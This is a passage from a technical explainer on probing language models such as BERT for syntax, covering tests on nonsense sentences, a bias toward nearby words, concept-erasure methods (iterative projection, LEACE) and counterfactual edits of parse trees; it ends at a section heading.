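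Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes don't isolate syntax and so shouldn't serve as evidence about it. They explicitly don't conclude that the networks lack syntax. The probes were trained on ordinary text, where meaning is a useful cue, and may have learned to rely on it even if the vectors also contain a tree that doesn't depend on meaning. Training the probes on Jabberwocky sentences would be a fairer test, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell didn't have enough pseudowords to do that.

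That seems slightly too strong, given their own results. On Jabberwocky sentences, where most of the content words have no meaning, the perceptron probe on BERT still scored 20.4 UUAS points more than the same probe on fixed word vectors with position information added. Word meaning can't explain this lead. The probe must be getting something from the function words, word endings and word order, which a human reader would also use to parse the sentence.

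### Nonsense made of real words

Pseudowords remove grammatical information as well as meaning. A network that has seen "put" many times can learn that it takes an object and a place, as in "put the cup on the table". It has not learned this kind of information for "glane". Some of the 15.4 points may therefore reflect unfamiliar words rather than a reliance on meaning.

In their study of phrase trees, Arps and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing a third or two thirds of the words in Penn Treebank sentences with real words that occur elsewhere in the same grammatical role. Their probes still performed well, but some of the resulting sentences were hardly grammatical, such as "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group".

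Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues made the replacements more carefully in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023). They replaced only content words, and only with words that had appeared elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to their head and the same kinds of dependents. Rules for each language then corrected details such as "a" and "an". Two annotators rated 78% of a small English sample as grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method.

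They tested DepProbe, the probe that also predicts heads and labels, on treebanks in five languages. The table shows how often it found the correct head. The nonsense scores are the ordinary scores minus the drops they report.

| Network | Language | Ordinary text (%) | Nonsense (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | English | 74.2 | 70.4 | 3.8 |
| mGPT | English | 58.9 | 53.4 | 5.5 |
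| RoBERTa | English | 70.9 | 67.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-2 | English | 53.1 | 49.5 | 3.6 |
| Multilingual BERT | Arabic | 63.1 | 55.8 | 7.3 |
| mGPT | Arabic | 59.5 | 46.9 | 12.6 |

mGPT is a multilingual network that, like GPT-2, reads from left to right. It lost more than multilingual BERT in all five languages, probably because its vector for a word can't draw on the words that follow. In every setting, the trained networks stayed at least 15.9 points ahead of the baselines on the stricter score that includes labels. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe does learn syntax independently of meaning.

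The English drops are much smaller than 15.4 points. The two studies use different probes and measures, but the gap suggests that much of the loss on Jabberwocky sentences came from the strangeness of the words. Consistent with this, *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) reports significant overlap between the neurons that matter for grammaticality judgments on English sentences and those that matter on Jabberwocky sentences.

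Replacing words this way still leaves other shortcuts. Each new word has appeared before in the role it now fills, so a probe can still use a word's typical role. The edges also span as many words as they did in the original text, so a bias toward linking nearby words is just as useful on the nonsense sentences.

### Nearby words

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested for this preference directly. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using the English Web Treebank. Then they scored individual edges in the treebank's test sentences and in 80,000 sentences they generated from a small grammar.

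The generated sentences vary one factor at a time. Adverbs put distance between subject and verb without adding another noun, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". Prepositional phrases add distance and an attractor, as in "The mouse by the cat moves". Nested relative clauses make the tree deeper but keep the innermost subject and verb adjacent, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves".

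In the sentences with adverbs, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Depth mattered too, since in the treebank the probes recovered edges whose head was ten levels below the root only about as well as the raw vectors did without any trained map. But when depth and distance had opposing effects, distance had the larger effect. In the nested relative clauses, the innermost subject and verb are the deepest pair but also the closest, and the probe recovered them best. The raw vectors did as well as the probes on these neighbouring pairs.

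A single prepositional phrase between subject and verb could mislead the polar probe. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it produced more wrong parses than correct ones. It did somewhat better on BERT-large, which reads in both directions. The probe made more errors when both nouns had the same grammatical number, so that the verb form fitted either, and when the verb was ungrammatical. Hewitt's example sentences, of which there were only four, had suggested that number makes little difference.

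The effect of matching nouns is odd if the model uses this tree for agreement. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models are more confident of the correct verb form when an attractor matches the subject, but such an attractor makes the probe's tree worse. So errors in the probe's tree and errors in the model's output don't increase together here. This doesn't settle whether the models use the tree, because a model can choose the right verb form from either noun when the two match.

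A word's predictability from its context had little effect on probe accuracy. In the treebank, the probes recovered edges between surprising words about as well as those between expected ones. In the generated sentences, accuracy rose slightly when the head was more surprising and fell when the dependent was more surprising. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that nonsense should reduce probe accuracy less than long or deep dependencies do. The small drops in accuracy on nonsense made of real words fit this prediction.

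Despite these weaknesses, the probes did far better overall than a baseline that predicts distance in the tree from distance in the sentence, and better than the raw vectors, so they aren't just linking neighbours. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several reasons for the bias. Most edges in the training data join adjacent words, which may teach the probe to expect them. The network may also store long-distance relations in a form that a linear map distorts, or may not represent them accurately. Only the last would be a fault of the network, and the experiment can't separate it from the others. Training a probe on data with more long edges would test the first explanation.

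### One score for each relation

Nearness can't be the whole explanation if the probe recovers relations of similar length at different rates. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore computed the share of edges that the probe recovers for each of 42 grammatical relations in the Penn Treebank. The overall UUAS is the average of these shares, weighted by the number of edges in each relation.

At each model's best layer, the overall score ranged from 76.2% for ModernBERT to 81.5% for the smaller BERT, with the much larger GPT-J at 78.3%. Scores for individual relations varied far more.

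| Relation | Example | Training edges | 90% of edges span at most | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "as well as" | 1,393 | 1 word | among the best |
| Passive auxiliary | "was eaten" | 7,448 | 2 words | among the best |
| Parataxis | "I learned my lesson: don't forget" | 1,643 | 17 words | among the worst |
| Adverbial clause | "burned because I forgot" | 6,210 | 17 words | even lower than parataxis |

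Adverbial clauses are about as common as passive auxiliaries and over four times as common as fixed phrases, so a shortage of training examples doesn't explain the low scores.

Two main factors predicted most of the differences. One was the average distance between the linked words, on a logarithmic scale. The other was the diversity of the heads, meaning how varied the words are that a relation attaches to. Vigneaux and colleagues measured diversity with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

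$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often word $x$ is the head, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of two words, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a relation has two possible heads, each used half the time, its diversity is 1 bit when the heads are unrelated, 0.42 bits when their similarity is 0.5, and 0 when they are interchangeable.

For BERT, the regression accounted for 74% of the variation between relations. Doubling all of a relation's distances lowers its predicted score by about 17 points, and one extra bit of head diversity lowers it by about 8. At the same average distance, relations with a wider spread of distances score higher. Each of these three effects had the same sign in all five models, though the effect of spread was not statistically significant in ModernBERT. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

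Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of head diversity as a limit on abstraction. If a network had a fully general notion of "object of a verb", the choice of verb shouldn't matter. But the probe may also contribute to the effect, because it has to bring heads and dependents together with one fixed matrix. This is harder when the heads' vectors differ a lot, even if later layers can identify the relation equally well for all of them.

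As a further check, they trained probes on a RoBERTa model that other researchers had pretrained on sentences with shuffled words. The probes' UUAS peaked at 9.3%. Distance no longer predicted which relations the probes recovered, and the regression explained only 20% of the variation. They conclude that the effects of distance and diversity are not artefacts of the scoring or properties of the treebank alone.

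The result is weaker than it looks, though. A random tree scores about 10% on sentences of 20 words, so this probe recovered practically nothing, and a score already at chance can't fall much further as distance grows. The gap between 9.3% and 81.5% also doesn't measure how much syntax BERT has learned. Training on shuffled text does little to make a network encode word order, and word order alone raises scores on this test a lot, as the chain's score shows.

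### Which syntax?

The scores so far also depend on the annotation scheme. Universal Dependencies (UD) links "ran" directly to "store" in the chef sentence, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) puts "to" between them, as the table for that sentence did. Even the baseline's score changes, since in "ran to the store" the chain gets two of the three edges right under SUD but only one under UD.

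Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained the structural probe on both UD and SUD in 13 languages. They used the depth probe to give each edge a direction, then measured how often a word was assigned the correct head. On multilingual BERT, UD scored 3 points higher than SUD in the seventh layer and 4 points higher with a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, the difference was 10 points or more. SUD scored higher in some layers for Basque and Turkish, and to a lesser extent for Finnish.

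Tree height, the number of edges from the root to the deepest word, best predicted UD's lead over SUD. SUD trees are usually taller because function words sit between content words. In Japanese, the average height rises from 4.40 under UD to 8.18 under SUD. In Turkish, which expresses many of the same relations with word endings, it rises only from 3.01 to 3.37. Across languages, the increase in height had a correlation of 0.82 with UD's lead. Edge length didn't explain the lead, since UD edges are slightly longer on average.

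Kulmizev and colleagues describe this as a better fit between the networks and UD. To test whether SUD trees are simply harder to learn, they trained full parsers on both schemes. The parsers found the correct head 89.9% of the time for UD and 89.6% for SUD, which is not a significant difference. This rules out a general difficulty with SUD but not a difficulty specific to the probe. Unlike a parser, the structural probe has to reproduce every distance in the tree, and taller trees contain longer distances. The parsers could also adjust BERT's weights. The better fit with UD may therefore come from the probe rather than from BERT.

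Evidence from parsers is mixed. *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing* (2025) reports that parsers mostly score better on Universal Dependencies (UD) than on altered versions of it, and that standard measures of a scheme's learnability don't fully explain why. The choice of linguistic formalism also matters beyond syntax trees. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) found that it substantially affected probing for semantic roles (who did what to whom) in multilingual BERT.

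Using dependency trees rather than phrase trees also limits what a score can cover. Arps and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree for the Penn Treebank by counting the groups of words that form a subtree. The phrase trees contain 97% of the groups in the dependency trees, but the dependency trees contain only 54% of the groups in the phrase trees. A perfect dependency score would therefore leave almost half of the phrase groupings untested.

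The vectors may also contain structure that the scheme leaves out. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* trained probes on UD distances in 13 models and then compared three questions:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The tree distance between the pronoun and the last verb is the same in all three questions, according to the automatic parser used to check the sentences. Yet in most layers of every model, the probe's distance was longer in the second question than in the first, and shorter in the third. The differences were modest, roughly 5% to 20% of the distance in the first question.

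The paper attributes the pattern to phases, units of clause structure in Chomsky's theory of grammar, and says that no surface property predicts it. Even if no single property does, two together could. In the second question, "to" separates the pronoun from the verb, and a bias towards neighbouring words would make the distance between them longer. In the third, "he ate" is a typical subject and verb, whereas "him" is usually an object, so the distance could be shorter than in "him eat". The paper responds to surface explanations with an activation-patching experiment that leaves the words of the clause unchanged.

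### What an average over natural text can show

Some constructions are so rare that they barely affect a probe's average score. By Vigneaux and colleagues' counts for each relation, the training portion of the Penn Treebank has 800,466 scored edges. Five relations, whose edges are mostly short, account for 49% of them: determiners, adjectives, nouns that modify other nouns, prepositions and the objects of prepositions. Four relations that link one clause to another (relative clauses, adverbial clauses, clausal complements and parataxis) account for 3.9%. A probe could miss all of these clause-linking edges and still have a UUAS of 96%.

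A high average score is good evidence for a modest claim. If a probe on a trained network clearly beats the chain, the majority tree and the same probe on an untrained network, training has made the scheme's edges easier to predict than they would be from position, common tree shapes or the architecture alone. If the probe keeps much of its lead on sentences that are grammatical but meaningless, it isn't relying mainly on how well the words' meanings fit together.

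The average can't show that the probe recovers the structures that made trees interesting, such as a subject separated from its verb by another noun, because these are too rare in ordinary text to affect the score much. The generated sentences of Diego-Simón and colleagues are more informative, because a preference for neighbours gives the wrong answer in "The keys to the cabinet are big". Separate scores by distance and by relation would make ordinary treebanks more informative too, provided that researchers split the baselines the same way, since the chain, for example, gets every edge between neighbours right and every longer edge wrong.

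## What happens when syntactic information is erased from a network?

Erasing the fifty extra slots of the invented network changes none of its predictions, which shows that it doesn't use the tree stored there. Researchers run the same test on real networks. If a network uses a property for a task, removing that property from its vectors should make the network worse at the task. But nobody knows in advance which parts of a real vector encode the property, so researchers use probes to find them.

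### Projecting a property out

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection. Suppose the property has two values, such as singular and plural. A linear classifier multiplies the word vector $h$ by a direction $w$, so its answer depends only on how far $h$ extends along $w$. Subtracting that part leaves the classifier with nothing to go on:

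$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Now $w\cdot h'=0$ for every word. Another classifier may still find the property along a different direction, so the procedure trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier predicts the property better than guessing the most common label. If a property has 41 values, the classifier has 41 directions, and each round removes all of them.

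In this invented example, each noun is a vector of two numbers. The first is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones. The second is 1 for people and −1 for objects.

| Word | Original vector | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| chefs | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| keys | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| key | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| chef | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |

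The classifier is a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. Here its direction is (1, 1). For "keys", $w\cdot h$ is 2 and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 2, so the projection subtracts (1, 1) and leaves (2, −2). A second classifier can still tell "keys" from "chef" and gets three of the four words right. Removing its direction as well leaves only zeros. This erases grammatical number, but it also erases the difference between people and objects, which we didn't mean to remove.

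### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the last layer of the smaller BERT, passed the result to the output layer, and measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

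They added two controls. Removing part of a vector can do harm whatever that part encodes, so they also removed the same number of random directions. Erasure might also remove properties that correlate with the target, so they attached the correct label to each erased vector as 32 extra numbers and retrained the output layer. If the loss of the target property caused the damage, accuracy should recover.

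| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) | After restoring the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
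| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A linear probe is about 25 percentage points more accurate than guessing at finding phrase boundaries, yet erasing them slightly improves word prediction. The probe's raw accuracy is lower for dependency labels, but erasing those ruins word prediction. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure. Six properties provide only weak evidence about probes in general, but the phrase boundary result is enough to show that a decodable property can be irrelevant to the output.

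Only the last five points of the accuracy drop can count as an effect of erasing dependency labels in particular. The erasure removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, and removing as many random directions cut accuracy to 12.3%. Restoring the labels didn't return accuracy to its original level, and Elazar and colleagues accept that the erasure must have removed unrelated information too. Even a full recovery would be hard to interpret, because retraining the output layer may repair some of the damage even without the labels.

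The results for part of speech are stronger, partly because the mistakes that followed are those one would expect from a network that lacks information about which kind of word belongs in a gap. When Elazar and colleagues hid a word and had BERT predict it from context, erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of times it predicted a noun or a verb rose from 200 to 3,982.

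### Boundaries may matter earlier

Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the last. They therefore also erased each property from one earlier layer at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase starts reduced performance most in layers 5 and 7, though the loss was small, and erasing phrase ends reduced it most in layer 6. Even at the last layer, erasing phrase ends with the word hidden lowered performance by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random removal. So the finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries holds only for the last layer, and most clearly when the word is visible in the input.

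When information is erased from an earlier layer, later layers can rebuild it. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers could recompute a word's part of speech from its neighbours. They could also recover it from the erased vector itself, because the projection removes only what a linear classifier can find. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from fixed word vectors until a linear classifier scored 49%, but a small neural network still recovered it with 85% accuracy. So if erasure has no effect, the network may not use the property, or it may have recovered it.

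### Damage to a network that never used the property

Erasing a property can also damage other information, which can make a network seem to use a property it ignores. In the example with chefs and keys, a later layer might ignore grammatical number and check only whether a noun refers to a person. After two rounds of projection, it would fail on every word, and we would wrongly conclude that it had been using number.

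Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this happens in practice. They trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "nobody" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so a classifier would normally learn to rely on them. To prevent this, they used training examples that either all contained such words or all lacked them. They then used iterative projection to erase information about negation from the classifier's vectors. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, even though it had never used negation.

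They also proved that this can happen even when the property is perfectly separable by itself. A classifier that maximises the distance to its boundary will include a correlated feature if doing so increases that distance, even when accuracy is already 100%. Removing random directions is a poor safeguard here, because they are unlikely to match the directions that encode the correlated feature.

### Gentler ways to erase

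The support vector machine in the example gave a poor direction because it depends only on the points nearest the boundary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed mean projection, which uses every point. It averages the vectors in each class and removes the direction between the two averages. The plural nouns in the example average (2, 0) and the singular ones (−2, 0), so the method removes the direction (4, 0). Both forms of "chef" end up at (0, 1) and both forms of "key" at (0, −1), so the projection has erased grammatical number without losing the other distinction.

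Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed one projection to hide gender in fixed word vectors from linear classifiers, while the iterative method needed 10 to 15. The iterative method also changed other properties of the vectors, and some of these changes looked like improvements. The researchers reproduced the changes by adding random projections to their own method, which suggests that many of the later iterative projections remove more or less arbitrary directions.

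Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why averages are the right thing to look at. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, under any of the usual convex training losses, exactly when every class has the same average vector. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}PW\,(h-\mu)$$

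Here $\mu$ is the average of all vectors. The matrix $W$ rescales the vectors so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and vary equally, $P$ keeps only the directions in which the class averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In effect, the method replaces the erased part of a vector with the best linear prediction from the rest. In the example, vectors for people tend to have a lower first number than vectors for objects, so LEACE moves both forms of "chef" to (−1, 1) and both forms of "key" to (1, −1). The average squared change is 4, compared with 5 for mean projection and 6 for the iterative method.

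LEACE is still used, for example as the main eraser for a whole dataset in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). But neither LEACE nor mean projection solves the problem of correlated properties. If most of the plural nouns in the data referred to people, the class averages would also reflect that difference, and both methods would erase some information about whether a noun refers to a person.

### Which conclusions survived

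Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, used all three methods to repeat the BERT experiment for three of the six properties. Accuracy before erasure was again 94.1%.

| Property | Method | Directions removed | After erasure (%) | After random removal (%) | After restoring the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
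| Dependency label | Iterative | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 96.6 |
| Part of speech, fine | Iterative | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 92.2 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 96.8 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| Part of speech, coarse | Iterative | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 96.6 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
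| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 96.8 |

In this replication, iterative projection failed its control for dependency labels and fine part of speech, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions that encode those properties. (The count of 779 directions exceeds the 768 dimensions because some directions overlap.) With the other two methods, removing random directions had almost no effect, while erasing the property clearly lowered accuracy. The original conclusion that BERT uses these three properties therefore holds, with better evidence than before.

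The effect is much smaller with two gentler erasure methods. Erasing dependency labels leads to a loss of 7 or 15 points, depending on the method, instead of 87. When BERT has to guess a hidden word, the loss is 9 or 12 points out of 57. This disagreement between the two methods is a reason not to treat the loss as a measure of how heavily BERT relies on a property. Dependency labels also overlap with parts of speech, since a word labelled "determiner" in the tree is nearly always a determiner. Some of the remaining loss may therefore come from erasing part of speech, and the restoration control can't rule this out, because restoring the dependency label also restores much of the part of speech.

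Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't retest named entities or phrase boundaries, because the original data were unavailable and they expected no clear result. The missing retest matters less for phrase boundaries, where erasure had no effect. Critics say iterative projection removes too much information, but that can't explain the lack of an effect.

Using an erasure method that removes less information can also change which layer appears to matter most for a property. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, iterative projection did the most damage in layer 6 and LEACE in layer 11. Iterative projection removed 360 independent dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect in layer 11 for visible words, after subtracting the effect of random removal.

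Belrose and colleagues then erased part of speech from every layer of larger models that predict the next word. The loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal left it at 0.69. They call this strong evidence that such models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. That seems fair for the LLaMA models, but three of the four Pythia models they tested became worse than a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token, which suggests that the erasure damaged more than the models' ability to use part of speech.

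### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Erasing a property is more informative when the task can't be done without it. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on subject-verb agreement, which requires predicting the correct form of a hidden verb, such as "goes" or "go". They used iterative projection on sentences from Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia data to erase number in one layer at a time, either from the subject's vector or from the vector at the hidden verb's position. The table shows how many points of accuracy BERT lost.

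| Layer | Erased at the subject | Erased at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing as many random directions from these layers lowered performance by at most 1 point. BERT therefore depends on grammatical number in the subject's vector in the early layers and at the verb's position in the last few. A linear probe can decode number from nouns almost perfectly in every layer, even though erasing it from the subject in layers 9 to 12 makes no difference.

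Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Removing directions learned from verbs did no harm at the subject's position, and removing directions learned from nouns had little effect at the verb's position. This is a better control than removing random directions, because these directions encode the same property elsewhere. It also partly addresses the worry about iterative projection, which removed as many as 70 directions here.

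In layer 8, erasing number in either place barely lowers performance, although BERT must still have it somewhere. It may be stored in other words by then, or in both places at once, so that one copy makes up for the loss of the other. To trace its path, Lasri and colleagues blocked BERT's attention to the subject. Stopping the verb's position from drawing on the subject directly lowered performance by about 10 points, while stopping every word from doing so lowered it by up to 40. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence.

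### What a loss of accuracy leaves open

These experiments show that BERT gets the verb's number largely from the subject, but not how it identifies the subject. It could follow a syntax tree, or it could use a shortcut that picks the right noun in most Wikipedia sentences. Erasing the subject's number would lower accuracy in both cases. Lasri and colleagues make no claim about BERT's syntactic abilities and treat agreement only as a task that requires number.

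If a network uses a property, we expect it to do worse when that property is erased, but we usually can't predict which wrong answers it will give. Many kinds of damage make a network do worse, so a drop in performance alone doesn't show that the network used the property. BERT's replacement of function words with nouns and verbs is a partial exception, because those errors matched the information that was erased.

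An erased vector may also be unlike any the network has processed. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that every English noun in a sentence is singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to a vector without grammatical number. They trained separate probes to score, from 0 to 1, how completely interventions on BERT's last layer changed the target property. Iterative projection scored 0.33, while a method that used the same kind of classifiers to write in the opposite number scored 1.00. Writing in the opposite number also allows a more specific prediction, since a network that uses the subject's number should then choose the other form of the verb.

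## What happens when a different parse is written into the vectors?

Some sentences have two correct trees. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing verb is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog falling, and "was" if she saw the boy while the dog was falling. If a researcher edits a network's vectors for this sentence to encode one tree or the other, and the network uses the tree, its verb should change to match.

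### Editing vectors until the probe reports another tree

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used probes to make such edits:

1. Run the sentence through the first few layers of BERT and save the word vectors.
2. Apply a trained probe and measure how far its predictions are from the desired tree.
3. Calculate which small change to the vectors would reduce this error, make the change, and repeat until the error stops falling.
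4. Put the edited vectors back and let the remaining layers run.

In its simplest form, each update is

$$z' \leftarrow z'-\eta\,\nabla_{z'}L\big(f(z'),t'\big)$$

where $z'$ stands for the edited vectors, $f$ for the probe, $t'$ for the desired tree, $L$ for the error and $\eta$ for the size of the step. This is the procedure that normally trains a probe, except that the probe now stays fixed and the vectors change. The results are counterfactual vectors, which encode a parse that the network may not have chosen.

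Tucker and colleagues edited the vectors for every sentence twice, once towards each of its two parse trees. This guards against the main weakness of erasure, which is that any damage to the vectors can lower accuracy. There is no reason to expect damage alone to favour "were" after one edit and "was" after the other.

They wrote four sets of ambiguous sentences, two for a large BERT trained to predict hidden words and two for a BERT trained further (fine-tuned) to answer questions about a text.

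| Task | Example | One tree implies | The other implies | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | "were" | "was" | 243 |
| Fill the gap | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | an adverb, such as "immediately" | a noun or pronoun, such as "she" | 60 |
| Answer a question | The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge. Who was desperate? | both groups | the rich men | 192 |
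| Answer a question | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | the girl | the boy | 144 |

On the gap-filling tasks, edits made with a distance probe built from a three-layer neural network shifted BERT's predictions towards words that fit the new parse. Plural verbs were significantly more likely after an edit towards the plural tree than after one towards the singular tree, in layers 4 to 21. Adverbs in the second set showed the same kind of effect in layers 5 to 19. Edits with a linear distance probe had a weaker effect, and edits with a depth probe had no consistent effect. Tucker and colleagues concluded that this BERT relies on something like tree distance when it predicts words.

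The question-answering BERT's answers, by contrast, depended more on which layer received the edit than on which tree the edit encoded, even though probes recovered trees from the model well and its edited vectors decoded to the new trees. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the network might not use the syntax its vectors contain, but acknowledged that they couldn't prove this.

### A second copy of the tree

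An edit can also leave the network's output unchanged even though the network uses depth. Suppose a network stores each word's depth twice, so that "store" in the chef sentence has the numbers (4, 4), and the later layers read only the first. A probe needs just one copy and may learn the second. If a researcher then edits the vector until the probe predicts a depth of 1, the numbers become (4, 1), because changing the first has no effect on the probe's error. The later layers still read 4, so the output stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network doesn't use depth.

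In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) looked for such copies in the smaller BERT and in fine-tuned versions of it. They split each 768-number word vector in the fourth layer into two halves and trained neural networks to estimate the mutual information between each half and the word's depth. The table gives these estimates in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

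| Network | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden words | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned for question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuned for inference between sentences | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

In the first network, the two halves of the vector hold much of the same information about depth. The whole vector holds 2.7 nats, hardly more than the second half alone. If the halves held separate information, the whole would hold at least their sum, which is 4.8 nats.

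We would expect this even without training, given Pimentel and colleagues' argument from mutual information. Half a vector probably still differs from sentence to sentence, and if so, it determines the tree as fully as the whole vector does. The more useful finding is that a small neural network can extract depth from either half, so a probe can use either one.

### Probes that read every copy

The remedy was dropout, which randomly zeroes a probe's inputs during training. Hewitt and Liang had tried it as a way to make probes more selective. A probe trained with dropout learns to use every copy of the syntactic information, because any single copy is often missing. Gradient descent through the trained probe then changes all the copies, including any that the network uses.

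Training the probes with dropout overturned the negative result for question answering. On sentences such as "I saw the men and the women were tall", followed by "Who was tall?", edits at layer 2 shifted the network's predictions by at most 2% with an ordinary distance probe, but by roughly 20% with one trained with half its inputs dropped. The effects were smaller for relative clauses and for sentences like the one with the telescope, but with depth probes, every dropout rate tested produced larger effects than no dropout.

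The 2022 experiments didn't exactly repeat those of 2021, because they used a smaller question-answering network. But ordinary probes had little effect on the new network too, so the difference in results comes mostly from the change of probe. Training the probe for longer also helped, since an ordinary distance probe had a larger effect when Tucker and colleagues allowed 100 passes through the data than when they trained it for 30, as in 2021.

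Dropout also changed the result for depth probes, which now had clear effects on the BERT model that predicts masked words. The earlier contrast between distance and depth may therefore have been an artefact of the probes.

But dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing, so the probe that recovers the most accurate trees is not necessarily the best one for finding what the network uses.

Tucker and colleagues then wrote correct trees into the question-answering network. They used 288 prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?", where "were" shows that the answer is the keys. Editing the fourth layer towards the correct tree generally improved the answers. This is particularly good evidence that the network uses the parse, because it is hard to see how damaging the vectors could improve its answers.

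Tucker and colleagues found no effect in two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The probability of each answer never moved by more than 1%, and they suggest that these networks may not use syntax. Most of this evidence is weak, because both networks judged that the second sentence followed from the first in all of these prompts, whatever the vectors encoded.

In a further test, the networks had to recognise that "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't imply "The actor danced". One network was already 99% accurate, so a correct tree could hardly improve it. The other always answered that the second sentence followed, and was right half the time. Writing the correct tree into its vectors didn't help, although it had plenty of room to improve. This is the most informative of these negative results, but it would be unwise to treat it as final after the reversal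 on question answering.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

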